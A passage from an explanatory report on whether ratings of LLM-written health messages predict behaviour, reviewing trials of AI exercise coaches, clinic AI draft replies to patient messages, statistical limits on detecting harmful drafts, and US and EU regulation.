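| B | 2, 4, 6 | 15, 25, 35 | 4 | 25 |

Message A has the higher average rating, but message B gets people to walk more, so a team that chose by rating would choose the less effective message. This is true even though ratings and minutes walked correlate at 0.83 across the six people.

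This pattern could arise because smokers who have already set a date to quit are likely to find an anti-smoking advertisement convincing, while committed smokers are likely to find it stupid. Six months later, more of the first group will have quit, even if the advertisement had no effect. Many studies have found that people who already lean towards a recommended behaviour rate messages about it more highly. If this explanation is right, ratings predict who is ready to change better than they predict which messages will change people's behaviour.

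In *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?*, Dillard and colleagues fitted statistical models to two surveys about messages that use fear, with 202 and 204 people. A model in which judging a message effective led to persuasion fitted the data better than one in which being persuaded led people to judge it effective. Surveys taken at a single moment are weak evidence about cause and effect, because someone's readiness to change could cause both the judgement and the persuasion.

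### Experiments and the wording of the question

Randomised experiments provide stronger evidence, because a person's readiness to change can't determine which message they see. In one trial, 1,514 US adolescents who vaped or were open to vaping watched videos in three weekly sessions. Some saw advertisements from The Real Cost, a US Food and Drug Administration campaign, and others saw neutral videos about vaping.

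The adolescents rated the campaign's advertisements much higher than the neutral videos for discouraging them from vaping (an SMD of 0.89). A week after the last session, those who had seen the advertisements were also less open to vaping (an SMD of 0.17). The advertisements did better on both measures, as the defenders would predict. But the neutral videos consisted of text about topics such as nicotine farming, so it was clear even without ratings that they would discourage vaping less.

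The trial also compared two sets of real advertisements, which is closer to the choice a campaign team faces. Advertisements about damage to health were rated higher than those about addiction (SMD = 0.21). The difference in openness to vaping also favoured the health-damage advertisements, but it was small and could easily be due to chance (SMD = 0.05, p = 0.45).

In the first comparison, the effect was about a fifth of the size of the rating gap (0.17 / 0.89 = 0.19). In the second, the same proportion would give an effect of 0.04 for a rating gap of 0.21, close to the 0.05 that the researchers found. This suggests that effects may be about a fifth as large as rating gaps, but two comparisons from one trial can't establish a general rule.

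How well ratings predict behaviour also depends on what raters are asked. Jongenelis and colleagues showed 3,001 Australian drinkers one of three messages, such as "Keep count of your drinks", and asked how far they agreed with six statements. Four were about the message's effect on the reader, such as that it "motivates me to reduce the amount of alcohol I drink". The other two were about the message itself, that it was easy to understand and that it was believable. Three weeks later, 1,749 of the drinkers reported how often they had followed the advice.

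Agreement with the four statements about effects predicted people's behaviour, with a standardised coefficient of 0.17 after adjusting for how often they had done the behaviour before. The coefficient for the two statements about the message was 0.07 and was no longer significant when the researchers included both kinds of statement in the analysis. The single item "easy to understand" did not predict behaviour. In the vaping trial, too, ratings of a message's effect on the viewer predicted openness to vaping better than ratings of whether it was informative, convincing or attention-grabbing.

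These findings are correlations between people, so O'Keefe's objection applies to them as well. But they still matter for interpreting the LLM comparisons, in which raters mostly judged qualities of the text, such as whether it was professional, clear or engaging. When Haag and colleagues did ask about effectiveness, they asked how a message would affect a fictional patient, whereas the most predictive questions in the alcohol study were about the message's effect on the reader.

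### Choosing between two messages

When a team uses ratings to choose between two messages, the value of a 58% hit rate depends on how much the messages' effects differ, and the difference is usually small. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 design choices, such as whether to tell a story or whether to stress gains or losses. Some forms were more persuasive on average, but not by much.

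Suppose a health department has two text messages that invite people to book a check-up, and 10,000 people to send them to. Message A would get 11% of recipients to book and message B would get 10%, but the department doesn't know this. If it picks a message by some method, the expected gain over tossing a coin is:

extra bookings = (hit rate − 0.5) × difference between the messages × number of recipients

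For ratings, that is 0.08 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 8 bookings. The department could instead send each message to 1,000 randomly chosen people, count the bookings, and send the one with more bookings to the remaining 8,000. With samples of that size, message A would get more bookings about 77% of the time.

| Method | Chance of choosing A | Expected bookings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 1,050 |
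| Choose the message with the higher rating | 58% | 1,058 |
| Test each on 1,000 people, then send the winner | 77% | 1,071 |
| Know the answer beforehand | 100% | 1,100 |

Under these assumptions, a test with about 80 recipients per message would pick the better message as often as ratings do. The 58% is an average over many kinds of message, so ratings could do better or worse for any particular pair. Ratings may also be good at catching drafts that insult or confuse people, and that check is worth doing. For choosing between two decent drafts, a small trial on real recipients is a better use of a department's time.

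Behaviour isn't always easy to count, and O'Keefe has examined whether researchers can measure attitudes or intentions instead. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) covers 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message. The differences between messages were "strikingly similar" whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. A team can therefore show each message to a separate random group and ask people whether they intend to book, without waiting to see who does.

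Researchers can compare groups' attitudes after people have read a message, or they can ask people how persuasive the message is. Both methods use a questionnaire, but comparing groups can show whether the message influenced its readers, while persuasiveness ratings only record their opinions of it. The vaccine attitudes that Karinshak and colleagues measured after each person had read one message are therefore better evidence of an effect than the ratings in most LLM comparisons, although they don't show whether anyone got vaccinated.

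### Trials that counted steps

Few researchers have measured what people do after using an LLM for their health. *Large language models for promoting physical activity* (Silacci, Boldi and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 studies of LLM systems that encourage exercise, found in a search up to April 2026. Three measured physical activity objectively. The other ten, including the one by Haag and colleagues, relied on people's own reports, expert opinion or technical tests.

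In one of the three studies, Jörke and colleagues compared Bloom, an exercise app with an LLM coach called Beebo, with a version without the LLM. They recruited 158 people, including experts and other raters as well as the people who used the app. Both groups of users became more active than at the start, with no clear difference between the groups.

People with the LLM coach also used the app much more, and kept using it for longer, than people without the coach. They reported enjoying exercise more, being kinder to themselves and believing more strongly that activity would do them good. Jörke and colleagues suggest that a coach may change how people think about exercise before it changes how much they do. That is possible, but they did not test whether these differences in attitude were statistically significant, and only a longer trial could show whether more exercise follows.

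The reason activity rose in both groups is also unclear. It could be the features the two versions shared, or people making an effort because they had just joined a study. An app maker that tested only the LLM version would have seen activity rise and could easily have credited the coach.

Silacci's six-month trial included 280 young adults with an average age of 21. Some had a human exercise partner, some had an LLM-simulated partner that appeared as either a human or a cyborg, and the rest were in a control group. Participants with a human partner logged more steps than those with the cyborg partner, but no kind of partner raised activity above the control group's level.

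Participants rated AI partners higher than human partners on one measure of the relationship, working alliance, which is a sense of working together towards a goal. In interviews, they described human partners as authentic but inconsistent, and AI partners as always available, encouraging and unlikely to judge them. But they associated human partners with accountability, and it may be easier to let down a partner who is unlikely to judge.

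In this trial, the partner with the higher alliance score therefore had the lower step count. Participants also rated human partners higher on social presence, the feeling that someone is really there. Those ratings did match the order of the step counts, but nobody knew in advance which rating would do so.

More than half the participants (54%) dropped out, which weakens any conclusion about steps. Silacci also screened the studies for the review and judged their quality, including this trial's, without a second reviewer. The published judgement is not lenient, however, and describes the result for behaviour as "largely null".

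The third trial is the most encouraging. Sun and colleagues divided 66 adults among a humorous chatbot, a chatbot without humour and a control group. People with the humorous chatbot increased their step counts more than the other two groups, while the chatbot without humour did no better than the control. The researchers attributed the effect to engagement, which people reported in short surveys during the trial, and found no change in motivation.

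This trial is evidence that an engaging style can matter for behaviour, which supports taking ratings of engagement seriously. It also shows that using an LLM isn't enough by itself, since two chatbots that differed in tone had different results. Silacci and colleagues say the trial report doesn't fully explain how the researchers randomised people, whether the groups were similar at the start, or how many people dropped out.

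All three trials involved conversations or simulated partners, and none compared messages written by a model with messages written by a clinician. They can show whether an LLM system makes people more active, but not whether GPT-4's higher blind ratings would translate into more steps.

### Intentions and actual practice

Intentions are closer to behaviour than liking is, but they can rise without much change in behaviour. *Large Language Model Agents for Improving Engagement with Behavior Change Interventions* (Kumar, Yoo and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that measured both intentions and behaviour for mindfulness exercises.

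In one study, 502 people recruited online took part in a single session. They were given a GPT-3 chatbot that provided information about mindfulness, a tutorial video, a GPT-3 chatbot that helped them reflect on the experience, some combination of these, or none. People who used the information chatbot before the video, or the reflection chatbot after it, reported stronger intentions to practise than people who used no chatbot. Users found both chatbots useful but repetitive, and they missed small talk, especially from the information chatbot.

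For the second experiment, Kumar and colleagues switched to GPT-4 and gave the information chatbot a name, Mindy, and a friendly manner. They sent instructional videos and a reminder every two days for three weeks to 54 people who wanted to learn mindfulness. They randomly chose half of the participants who could talk to Mindy through a link in the reminder, and randomly chose half who could talk to the reflection chatbot after each video.

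| Chatbot | Intention to practise (first experiment) | Practice over three weeks (second experiment) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Higher | 18% more exercises started, 12% more completed |
| Reflection | Higher | No significant difference |

The first experiment suggested that both chatbots would work, but the reflection chatbot did not work as expected. This surprised Kumar and colleagues, because it was the one designed to help people plan their next session. Its position may explain part of the result. People saw it only after watching a video, when they were already practising, whereas Mindy was in the email that arrived on days when they might not otherwise have practised.

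The comparison between the experiments is imperfect because both the chatbots and the participants differed. Mindy's friendliness or the newer model may have made the difference, and the people in the second experiment had come to learn mindfulness rather than to earn money from a short task. With about 27 people per group in each comparison, the researchers could also have missed a moderate effect of the reflection chatbot.

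A rise in intentions can also have little to do with the system researchers are testing. Silacci and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hoang and colleagues compared an LLM coach that adapted to people's motivation with a simpler one. The 140 participants were more ready to change after talking to either coach, and the difference between the coaches was not significant. People who agreed on a plan with the coach became more ready to change than those who didn't, but they may have been keener to begin with.

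### Training a system on what people like

Some message systems learn from feedback, so the choice of what to measure affects which messages they send as well as how they are evaluated. A bandit algorithm, for example, gradually favours the options that have done best while still occasionally trying the others. In a health app, the options might be kinds of message, judged by step counts or ratings.

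Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, combined a bandit with an LLM. For 28 days, people in Canada received one message a day about physical activity, after answering questions about their state of mind and writing a few words about their day. The bandit chose among four kinds of message: a prompt to keep track of one's activity, the benefits of exercise, the costs of inactivity, and a comparison with other people. It worked like this:

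1. It kept an estimate of how well each kind of message would do for someone in that state of mind, along with how uncertain the estimate was.
2. It drew a random plausible value for each kind from that estimate. A kind it knew little about could draw a very high or very low value, so it got a chance now and then.
3. It chose the kind with the highest draw.
4. The person rated the message from 1 to 5, and the bandit updated its estimates.

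Each day, the researchers randomly chose one of five ways of producing the message, so every participant received all five. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* is a second paper on the same 54 participants that adds interviews, and the two papers count as one study.

| Who chose the kind of message | Who wrote the text | Average rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | Psychologists (fixed templates) | 2.62 |
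| Bandit | Psychologists (fixed templates) | 2.76 |
| LLM | LLM | 3.79 |
| LLM that could see earlier messages and ratings | LLM | 3.89 |
| Bandit | LLM | 3.79 |

The LLM's texts scored about a point higher than the psychologists' templates, and the bandit made no detectable difference. Unlike in most blind comparisons, the raters were the recipients, who received the messages for a month, so the rating gap is more convincing evidence of what people like.

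The comparison put the templates at a disadvantage, however. They were shorter than the LLM's messages, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that length alone may have raised the ratings. The templates also couldn't respond to what people had written. One participant complained of writing a whole paragraph and then being told to write down the minutes walked. People will be annoyed by a system that asks about their day and ignores the answer, whoever wrote the message.

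Nobody measured whether participants walked more. Song and colleagues did use a questionnaire about motivation to exercise, but only 28 of the 93 people who enrolled completed it both before and after. Two answers changed noticeably on its five-point scale. People felt less guilty about not exercising (down 0.68) and agreed more that exercise is a waste of time (up 0.46). Neither change was statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. The second survey also fell in the final exam period, when one student wrote that exercise was "too precious to even think about right now". Everybody received messages produced in all five ways, so the survey couldn't have shown which of the five changed motivation.

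Ratings also varied with factors unrelated to the message. People in a better mood gave higher ratings, with a difference of about 0.6 of a point between the worst and best possible moods. This fits O'Keefe's suspicion that ratings partly reflect the rater. Ratings fell by about a quarter of a point over the four weeks.

The bandit in this study learned only from ratings. With enough data, it would become very good at sending messages that people like, even if those messages didn't make people walk more. Song and colleagues recommend that future studies use daily step counts or data from wearable devices, and a bandit could learn from those directly. Steps are a noisier signal than ratings, because the weather and work schedules affect them more than any message does, so the bandit would need more people or more time to learn.

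### Which trials were too small to tell

Across these studies, people like LLM systems and use them, while the results for behaviour are mixed.

| Study | Liking and use | Intention or motivation | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bloom (Jörke and colleagues) | App use higher with the LLM | More positive attitudes with the LLM | Activity rose with and without the LLM |
| Silacci's trial | Stronger alliance with AI partners, more social presence with human ones | No difference in feelings of competence | More steps with human partners than with the cyborg, none above control |
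| Sun and colleagues | Engagement explained the effect of humour | No change | More steps with the humorous chatbot |
| Kumar and colleagues | Both chatbots seen as useful | Higher with both | More practice with one of the two |
| Song and colleagues | LLM texts one point ahead | Small and unclear changes | Not measured |

Whether a missing difference in the last column means anything depends on the size of the trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual threshold, researchers need about this many people in each:

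people per group = 15.7 / SMD²

Detecting a standardised mean difference (SMD) of 0.5 requires 63 people per group, and detecting an SMD of 0.2 requires 393. The same formula, solved for the SMD, gives the smallest difference that each trial was likely to detect.

| Trial | People per group | Smallest SMD it was likely to detect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sun and colleagues | 22 | 0.84 |
| Kumar and colleagues, second experiment | 27 | 0.76 |
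| Silacci's trial | 70 at the start, about 32 after dropout | 0.47 to 0.70 |
| Bloom | At most 79 | 0.45 at best |

The real trials could do somewhat better than this because they measured people repeatedly and could compare them with their own starting point. But the effects they were looking for are probably much smaller than any figure in the table. The Real Cost advertisements, a professional national campaign, had an SMD of 0.17 against neutral videos. If GPT-4's lead of 0.64 on perceived effectiveness among Haag and colleagues' clinician raters shrank in the same proportion as in that trial, the effect on behaviour would be about 0.12, which would take roughly 1,100 people per group to detect.

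The proportion comes from one trial about vaping, so the 1,100 is only a rough guide to scale. Even so, the Bloom trial can only make a large advantage for the LLM coach unlikely. It can't show that the coach makes no difference to activity, and Jörke and colleagues did not design it to.

Small trials also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. With 22 people per group, a simple comparison of averages reaches statistical significance only if the observed SMD is at least 0.59. If the true effect of humour were 0.17, the trial by Sun and colleagues could have detected it only if chance made it look more than three times as large. The humorous chatbot may well have got people walking, but a larger trial would probably find a smaller effect.

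## Use in clinics and what a decision to deploy requires

Since 2023, without waiting for larger trials, several US health systems have used a feature in their record software, usually from the vendor Epic, that drafts replies to messages patients send through the online portal. The clinician sees the draft beside the patient's message and can edit it or write a new reply. The software logs every click, so researchers can study what clinicians do with the drafts as well as how they rate them.

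### The first pilots

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks in the summer of 2023. GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the patient's message, a few details from the record and the last clinic note. Clinicians started from the draft in an average of 20% of the replies for which one was available. This average counts each clinician equally, whether they answered five messages or 300. Across all 9,621 replies with a draft, the share was about 14%.

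Raters in the Reddit study by Ayers and colleagues, by comparison, preferred ChatGPT's reply 79% of the time. Both figures can be right, because raters choose between two finished texts, while a clinician who only wants to tell a patient to keep taking a tablet can type that faster than they can check a paragraph. A high rating is therefore a poor predictor of whether staff will use a draft.

Stanford's clinicians spent about 260 seconds on each reply before the pilot and 268 during it, a difference that chance could explain. Even so, their mental workload scores fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and their exhaustion scores fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4. Only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys, and there was no control group. The 14-point fall in workload is large for a tool that clinicians used for one reply in seven and that saved no measurable time, so some of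 it may be relief that the hospital was doing something about the inbox.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) had a stronger design. The researchers randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians at UC San Diego to get the drafts immediately or three weeks later, and also tracked 70 colleagues who never got them. Reading time rose by 21.8%, replies became 17.9% longer, and writing time fell by 5.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant. Before the pilot, a physician typically spent about 26 seconds reading a message and 70 writing the reply, so the drafts added roughly six seconds of reading and saved perhaps four of writing.

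Patients got longer replies for about the same effort, which is a gain if the extra text helps them. Some of that text was only pleasantries. In one example, a blind rater could easily have preferred the draft to the physician's edited reply. The patient's knee had improved but an elbow hurt, and the draft suggested that an X-ray or physiotherapy might be necessary. The physician kept the sentence about the knee and replaced the rest, explaining that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury and that an examination should come first.

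### Harmful drafts and the physicians who edit them

Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, tested how far editing changes a draft. Six radiation oncologists in Boston answered messages from invented cancer patients, first on their own and then by editing GPT-4's drafts. They judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%) and a risk of death in one. These drafts were usually wrong about how urgent the problem was, and less often about medical facts.

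The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169, and the edited versions 160. The edited versions were also closer in content to the drafts than to the oncologists' own replies. When writing unaided, the oncologists more often told patients to come in, urgently or otherwise, while the drafts had more education and self-care advice. The oncologists agreed with one another much more when they used the drafts (a kappa of 0.52, against 0.10 without).

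Chen and colleagues see a benefit in this consistency but also a danger that physicians were adopting the model's assessment when they should have taken only its wording. The study can't show which advice was better for patients, but it shows that having a doctor edit every reply is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested the safeguard by giving 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average participant missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts and that only one physician addressed all four. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), participants sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts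 were trustworthy.

A reviewer who misses two-thirds of the errors lowers the rate of bad messages by only a third. The physicians knew that no real patient would read their replies, so they may have been less careful than usual, but they may also have been more careful because researchers were watching. Nobody has published an equivalent test in a working inbox.

How clinicians edit also matters. In *Editing with AI*, nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. Telling the model what to change took less effort than editing the text by hand, but it introduced errors.

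### Later studies of real inboxes

Later studies cover more clinicians over longer periods. Some measure how long a clinician spends on a reply, and others measure turnaround, which is how long a patient waits for one.

| Setting | Use of drafts | Effect on time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford, 2023 | 20% | None detected |
| UC San Diego, 2023 | Not measured | Reading 22% longer, writing unchanged |
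| New York, 2023–2024 | 19% | Turnaround 7% shorter |
| A Dutch hospital | 58% | 153 seconds with a draft, 157 without |
| Columbia, from December 2024 | Not stated | Turnaround 9% longer after the rollout, 30% shorter for replies that used a draft |

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest rate of draft use, from the Netherlands, but clinicians kept a large part of the draft in only 43% of the replies that used one, or a quarter of all replies. In New York, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 staff for ten months. Better prompts raised use from 12% to 20%. Physicians preferred short drafts and support staff preferred more empathetic ones, so an average empathy rating would not show this difference. The system also wrote drafts for the 80%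 of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to look at.

At NYU Langone Health in New York, 16 primary care physicians rated the language model's drafts as equal to staff replies for information and better for style, but staff later left four in five drafts unused.

The Columbia study is by far the largest, with 983,154 replies by 1,542 clinicians. *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) reports that turnaround time rose by 8.6% after the hospital switched the drafts on, but that replies using a draft went out 29.5% faster. Yesil treats the 29.5% as time the tool saved, but clinicians chose when to use a draft, and they probably did so for easy messages they would have answered quickly anyway. The 8.6% rise could also have come from something else that changed around December 2024.

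Work outside office hours did not fall overall. Drafts were associated with fewer after-hours replies to daytime questions about test results (3.67 percentage points) and more after-hours replies to messages that arrived in the evening or at weekends (4.52 points). Having a draft ready may tempt doctors to reply outside working hours.

Two reviews find that AI drafts are rated well but used little in clinics. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*, describe 23 studies in which drafts were empathetic and about as good as experts' replies. One of those studies found that clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafts, most of them simulations, and reports low adoption in live pilots and a near-universal need for editing.

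### The Dartmouth study of July 2026

In July 2026, Dartmouth's release *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reported that physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing replies themselves. The release describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations at a large rural health system and refers to drafts by "the portal's AI". The trade press repeated the claim, for example in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026).

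The paper behind the release, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), is more modest. The researchers' hospital did not allow the models to be used on live messages. They generated drafts for old or partly synthetic messages, and no clinician edited one for a patient. They used about 144,000 of the conversations for training and 700 messages for testing. The release itself acknowledges that nobody has yet measured the time doctors spend editing.

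Seegmiller and colleagues estimated the editing by comparing each draft with a reply that a clinician had written to the same message:

1. A model checks, sentence by sentence, which parts of the clinician's reply also appear in the draft.
2. Recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains, so the rest would have to go in.
3. Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician's reply contains, so the rest would have to come out.
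4. The final score combines the two: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For example, suppose the clinician wrote four sentences and the draft has ten, two of which match the clinician's. Recall is 50%, precision is 20%, and the score is 0.29. The researchers read this as a 29% reduction in editing.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about what good replies contain, scored 0.26. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, the score was 0.24. By this measure, a leading model's draft is as useful as a colleague's, and much of the apparent editing burden comes from disagreement between clinicians.

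The measure also assumes that clinicians edit a draft until it matches the reply they would have written, which the oncologists in Boston did not do. If clinicians in practice accept reasonable drafts that differ from their own replies, the Dartmouth figures overstate the work of editing. The same habit lets errors through, so less editing isn't always better.

The study's data on what the replies contain are relevant to the blind ratings. The table gives the share of replies with each kind of content. The three models are small and open, and have no special training.

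| Content | Clinicians | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empathy | 85% | 94% |
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% |

The models' replies contained reassurance, explanations and recommendations, which make a reply look complete to a rater. Clinicians often asked for more information. In the release's example, a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the drug might require some adjustment in diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. Many of the clinicians were paid to write with a list of desirable content in front of them, so replies in ordinary practice may contain fewer questions and less sympathy. OpenAI's physician panel found that newer models ask for missing context more often.

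Poursoltan and colleagues found that messages interpreting clinical results took the most time each, but small corrections about scheduling took the most time in total because there were so many (summarised in Xi, 2026, *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*). A link to the appointment calendar might therefore save more time than a better model.

### What 150 harmless messages can't rule out

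A small study can detect a rate of seven dangerous drafts in a hundred. Current models should produce them much less often, which makes the remaining harm harder to measure.

GPT-4 wrote 150 responses in the study by Haag and colleagues. Suppose that raters had found every one of them harmless. If the true rate of harmful messages is *p*, the chance of drawing 150 harmless ones is (1 − *p*)^150. Statisticians usually rule out values of *p* that would make such a result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)^150 = 0.05 gives 2.0%, so any rate up to about 2% remains possible. There is a shortcut that works for any fairly large sample, called the rule of three:

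highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / number of harmless messages

The study could not have ruled out as many as 200 harmful messages a day from a service that sends one message a day to each of 10,000 patients.

| Harmless messages in the test | Highest plausible rate | Harmful messages a day among 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 2% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Even the 2% limit is optimistic, because the 150 responses cover only 15 situations. Ten GPT-4 responses to the same situation are likely to contain the same mistake. If the danger depends entirely on the situation, the effective sample size is 15 and the limit rises to 18%. The researchers also invented the situations, so the 15 aren't a random sample of those patients encounter.

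GPT-4's responses actually drew roughly two comments about possible harm, which would put the limit at about 4%. The clinicians' responses drew about four times as many, so a hospital has no reason to assume that clinicians do better.

Raters may also disagree about what counts as harmful. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a Nigerian study, clinicians agreed only moderately about the safety of replies (a kappa of 0.44 to 0.50), and less than they did about other qualities.

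The same limit applies to small clinical pilots. Google's medical chatbot AMIE interviewed patients before urgent primary care visits in Boston, and the physicians watching never had to stop a chat for any of the preset safety reasons, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). With 98 patients, that result is still compatible with physicians needing to stop up to 3% of chats.

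Researchers can do better than this without rating 30,000 random messages if they test rare dangers directly. Suppose that one patient in 1,000 has chest pain when a prompt is due. A random sample of 3,000 messages would include about three such cases. If researchers instead wrote 300 chest-pain cases and the model handled all of them safely, its failure rate in such cases would be at most about 1%. Across all patients, chest pain would then lead to at most 0.1% × 1% = 1 harmful message in 100,000, or one every ten days for 10,000 patients. This method covers only the dangers that researchers think to test.

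### What to find out before sending

Each gap in the rating evidence calls for a different kind of study.

| What the health service needs to know | Study that can supply it |
| --- | --- |
| Whether the message beats what patients get now | Randomised trial against the current template, rule-based prompt or usual reply |
| How often it fails in dangerous cases | Stress test on hundreds of risky cases, graded by specialists against a checklist |
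| Whether people act on it | Trial that counts steps, bookings or doses |
| Whether it serves some patients worse | Trial large enough to compare groups, plus error checks by language and age |
| Whether it still works after months | Long trial that keeps a comparison group |
| Whether reviewers catch mistakes | Planted errors in the working inbox |
| Whether an update changed anything | The same stress test, run again |

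A decision to deploy depends most on what the model's messages would replace, because that determines how good they have to be. In the blind comparisons, the alternative was usually a message that a person wrote for every case. In clinics, it may be a standard template, a reply that arrives four days late, or nothing. *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026) reports that messages from US patients rose by 153% between 2020 and 2025, so late replies are a realistic comparison. For an exercise app, the alternative would be the rule-based system that Haag and colleagues left out.

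Average results may not hold for every group of patients. The Stanford pilot excluded 2,596 of the 12,844 messages that clinicians answered, about one in five, because they were not in English, had an attachment or came from a relative or other proxy. It therefore has no results for people who write in Spanish or through a daughter, who are a good part of the patients for whom a clear reply matters most. A trial also needs about four times as many people to detect a difference in effect between two equal halves of its patients as to detect an overall effect of the same size.

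For prompts that arrive every day, researchers can use a micro-randomised trial. At each possible moment, the person is randomly assigned to get a prompt or not, and the phone records their steps over the next half hour. Each person supplies hundreds of comparisons, and the researchers can track how the effect fades as the messages become familiar. Ratings fell over four weeks in the study by Song and colleagues, but the effect on behaviour may fade at a different speed.

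A hospital needs to measure separately how well clinicians review drafts. It can add a few faulty drafts to the inbox each month, intercept any that a clinician tries to send, and count them. It also has to decide who reads incident reports and who can switch the system off, and write that into the contract with the vendor. Otherwise the named clinician is blamed for a faulty draft, even though the hospital chose to use the drafts and the vendor chose the model. To save money, Epic chose the model that sorted incoming messages at Stanford.

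Vendors replace models often, and a small change can matter. Rewording the prompt alone closed most of the gap between GPT-3.5 and a human coach. A service should therefore keep a fixed set of test cases, including every failure found so far, and rerun them after each change of model or prompt. In the US, makers of software that counts as a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA, describing the planned updates and how they will test them.

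### Medical devices, wellness products and notices

What the maker says the software is for largely determines whether a regulator checks any of this. Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some software out of that definition, including programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to any disease. Under its guidance *General Wellness: Policy for Low Risk Devices*, the FDA also does not intend to enforce device rules against low-risk products that promote a healthy habit as a way to reduce the risk of a chronic disease or live well with it, where the link between the habit and that benefit is well accepted.

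An app that sends walking prompts to the public falls under wellness. An app that uses blood pressure and cardiac risk to decide when people recovering from a heart attack should exercise is much closer to treatment, even if the two apps send identical prompts.

The Cures Act also excludes some software that advises clinicians, if they can review the basis for its recommendations and so don't rely primarily on them. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify. A tool that drafts replies might, but it may not meet this condition, since some oncologists adopted GPT-4's assessments. Chen and colleagues want such tools to be evaluated as rigorously as any medical device software.

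The EU's Medical Device Regulation also applies according to a product's intended purpose, and it excludes software for lifestyle and well-being. Its Rule 11 puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it before it goes on sale. A device that needs this assessment because of its AI is also high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs and design for human oversight, which includes helping overseers stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output.

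Those duties have not started yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency patient triage, and the later one is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules for medical devices apply in the meantime.

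The AI Act requires disclosure to patients only in some cases. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 has required that people who interact directly with an AI system be told so, unless it is obvious. This plausibly covers an app that writes and sends its own prompts, but is less likely to cover a reply that a doctor edits and sends. Text that informs the public on matters of public interest, which could include a vaccination campaign, needs no disclosure if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

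Since January 2025, a California law known as AB 3030 has required clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. Messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed are exempt. Both laws thus treat human review as a substitute for disclosure, even though the physicians in Biro's experiment reviewed faulty drafts and sent many of them unchanged. UC San Diego went further and, by default, added a line to drafted replies stating that part of the message was generated automatically.

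### Deploying now or waiting for trials

The case for deploying now is strongest for exercise prompts. No clinic can pay staff to write them every day, and a model's message costs almost nothing. People like the messages and can ignore them. If clinics wait, some patients may walk less this year than they would have with the prompts.

Suppose, hypothetically, that one recipient in 100 acts on a prompt, so that 10,000 daily messages produce 100 walks. If one message in 10,000 urges exercise on somebody who should rest, and such people are as likely as anyone else to act on it, there will be one ill-advised walk every 100 days, against roughly 10,000 good ones. If the rate is 2%, which a test of 150 messages can't rule out even when it finds no such message, there will be two ill-advised walks a day against 98 good ones. A hospital might accept the first ratio and refuse the second, but it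 can't determine from the ratings which one applies to its messages.

Those who would wait for trials can also point out that clinics could in the meantime send messages from a list of 50 prompts that a cardiologist has approved. Such a list is nearly as cheap as a language model, and its errors are easier to find. Patients who tire of a chatty app may delete it and miss the messages that mattered. Once every patient has the system, there is also no comparison group left. Columbia's researchers had to infer the effect of the drafts from records before and after the rollout, and it is still unclear whether the drafts slowed replies down.

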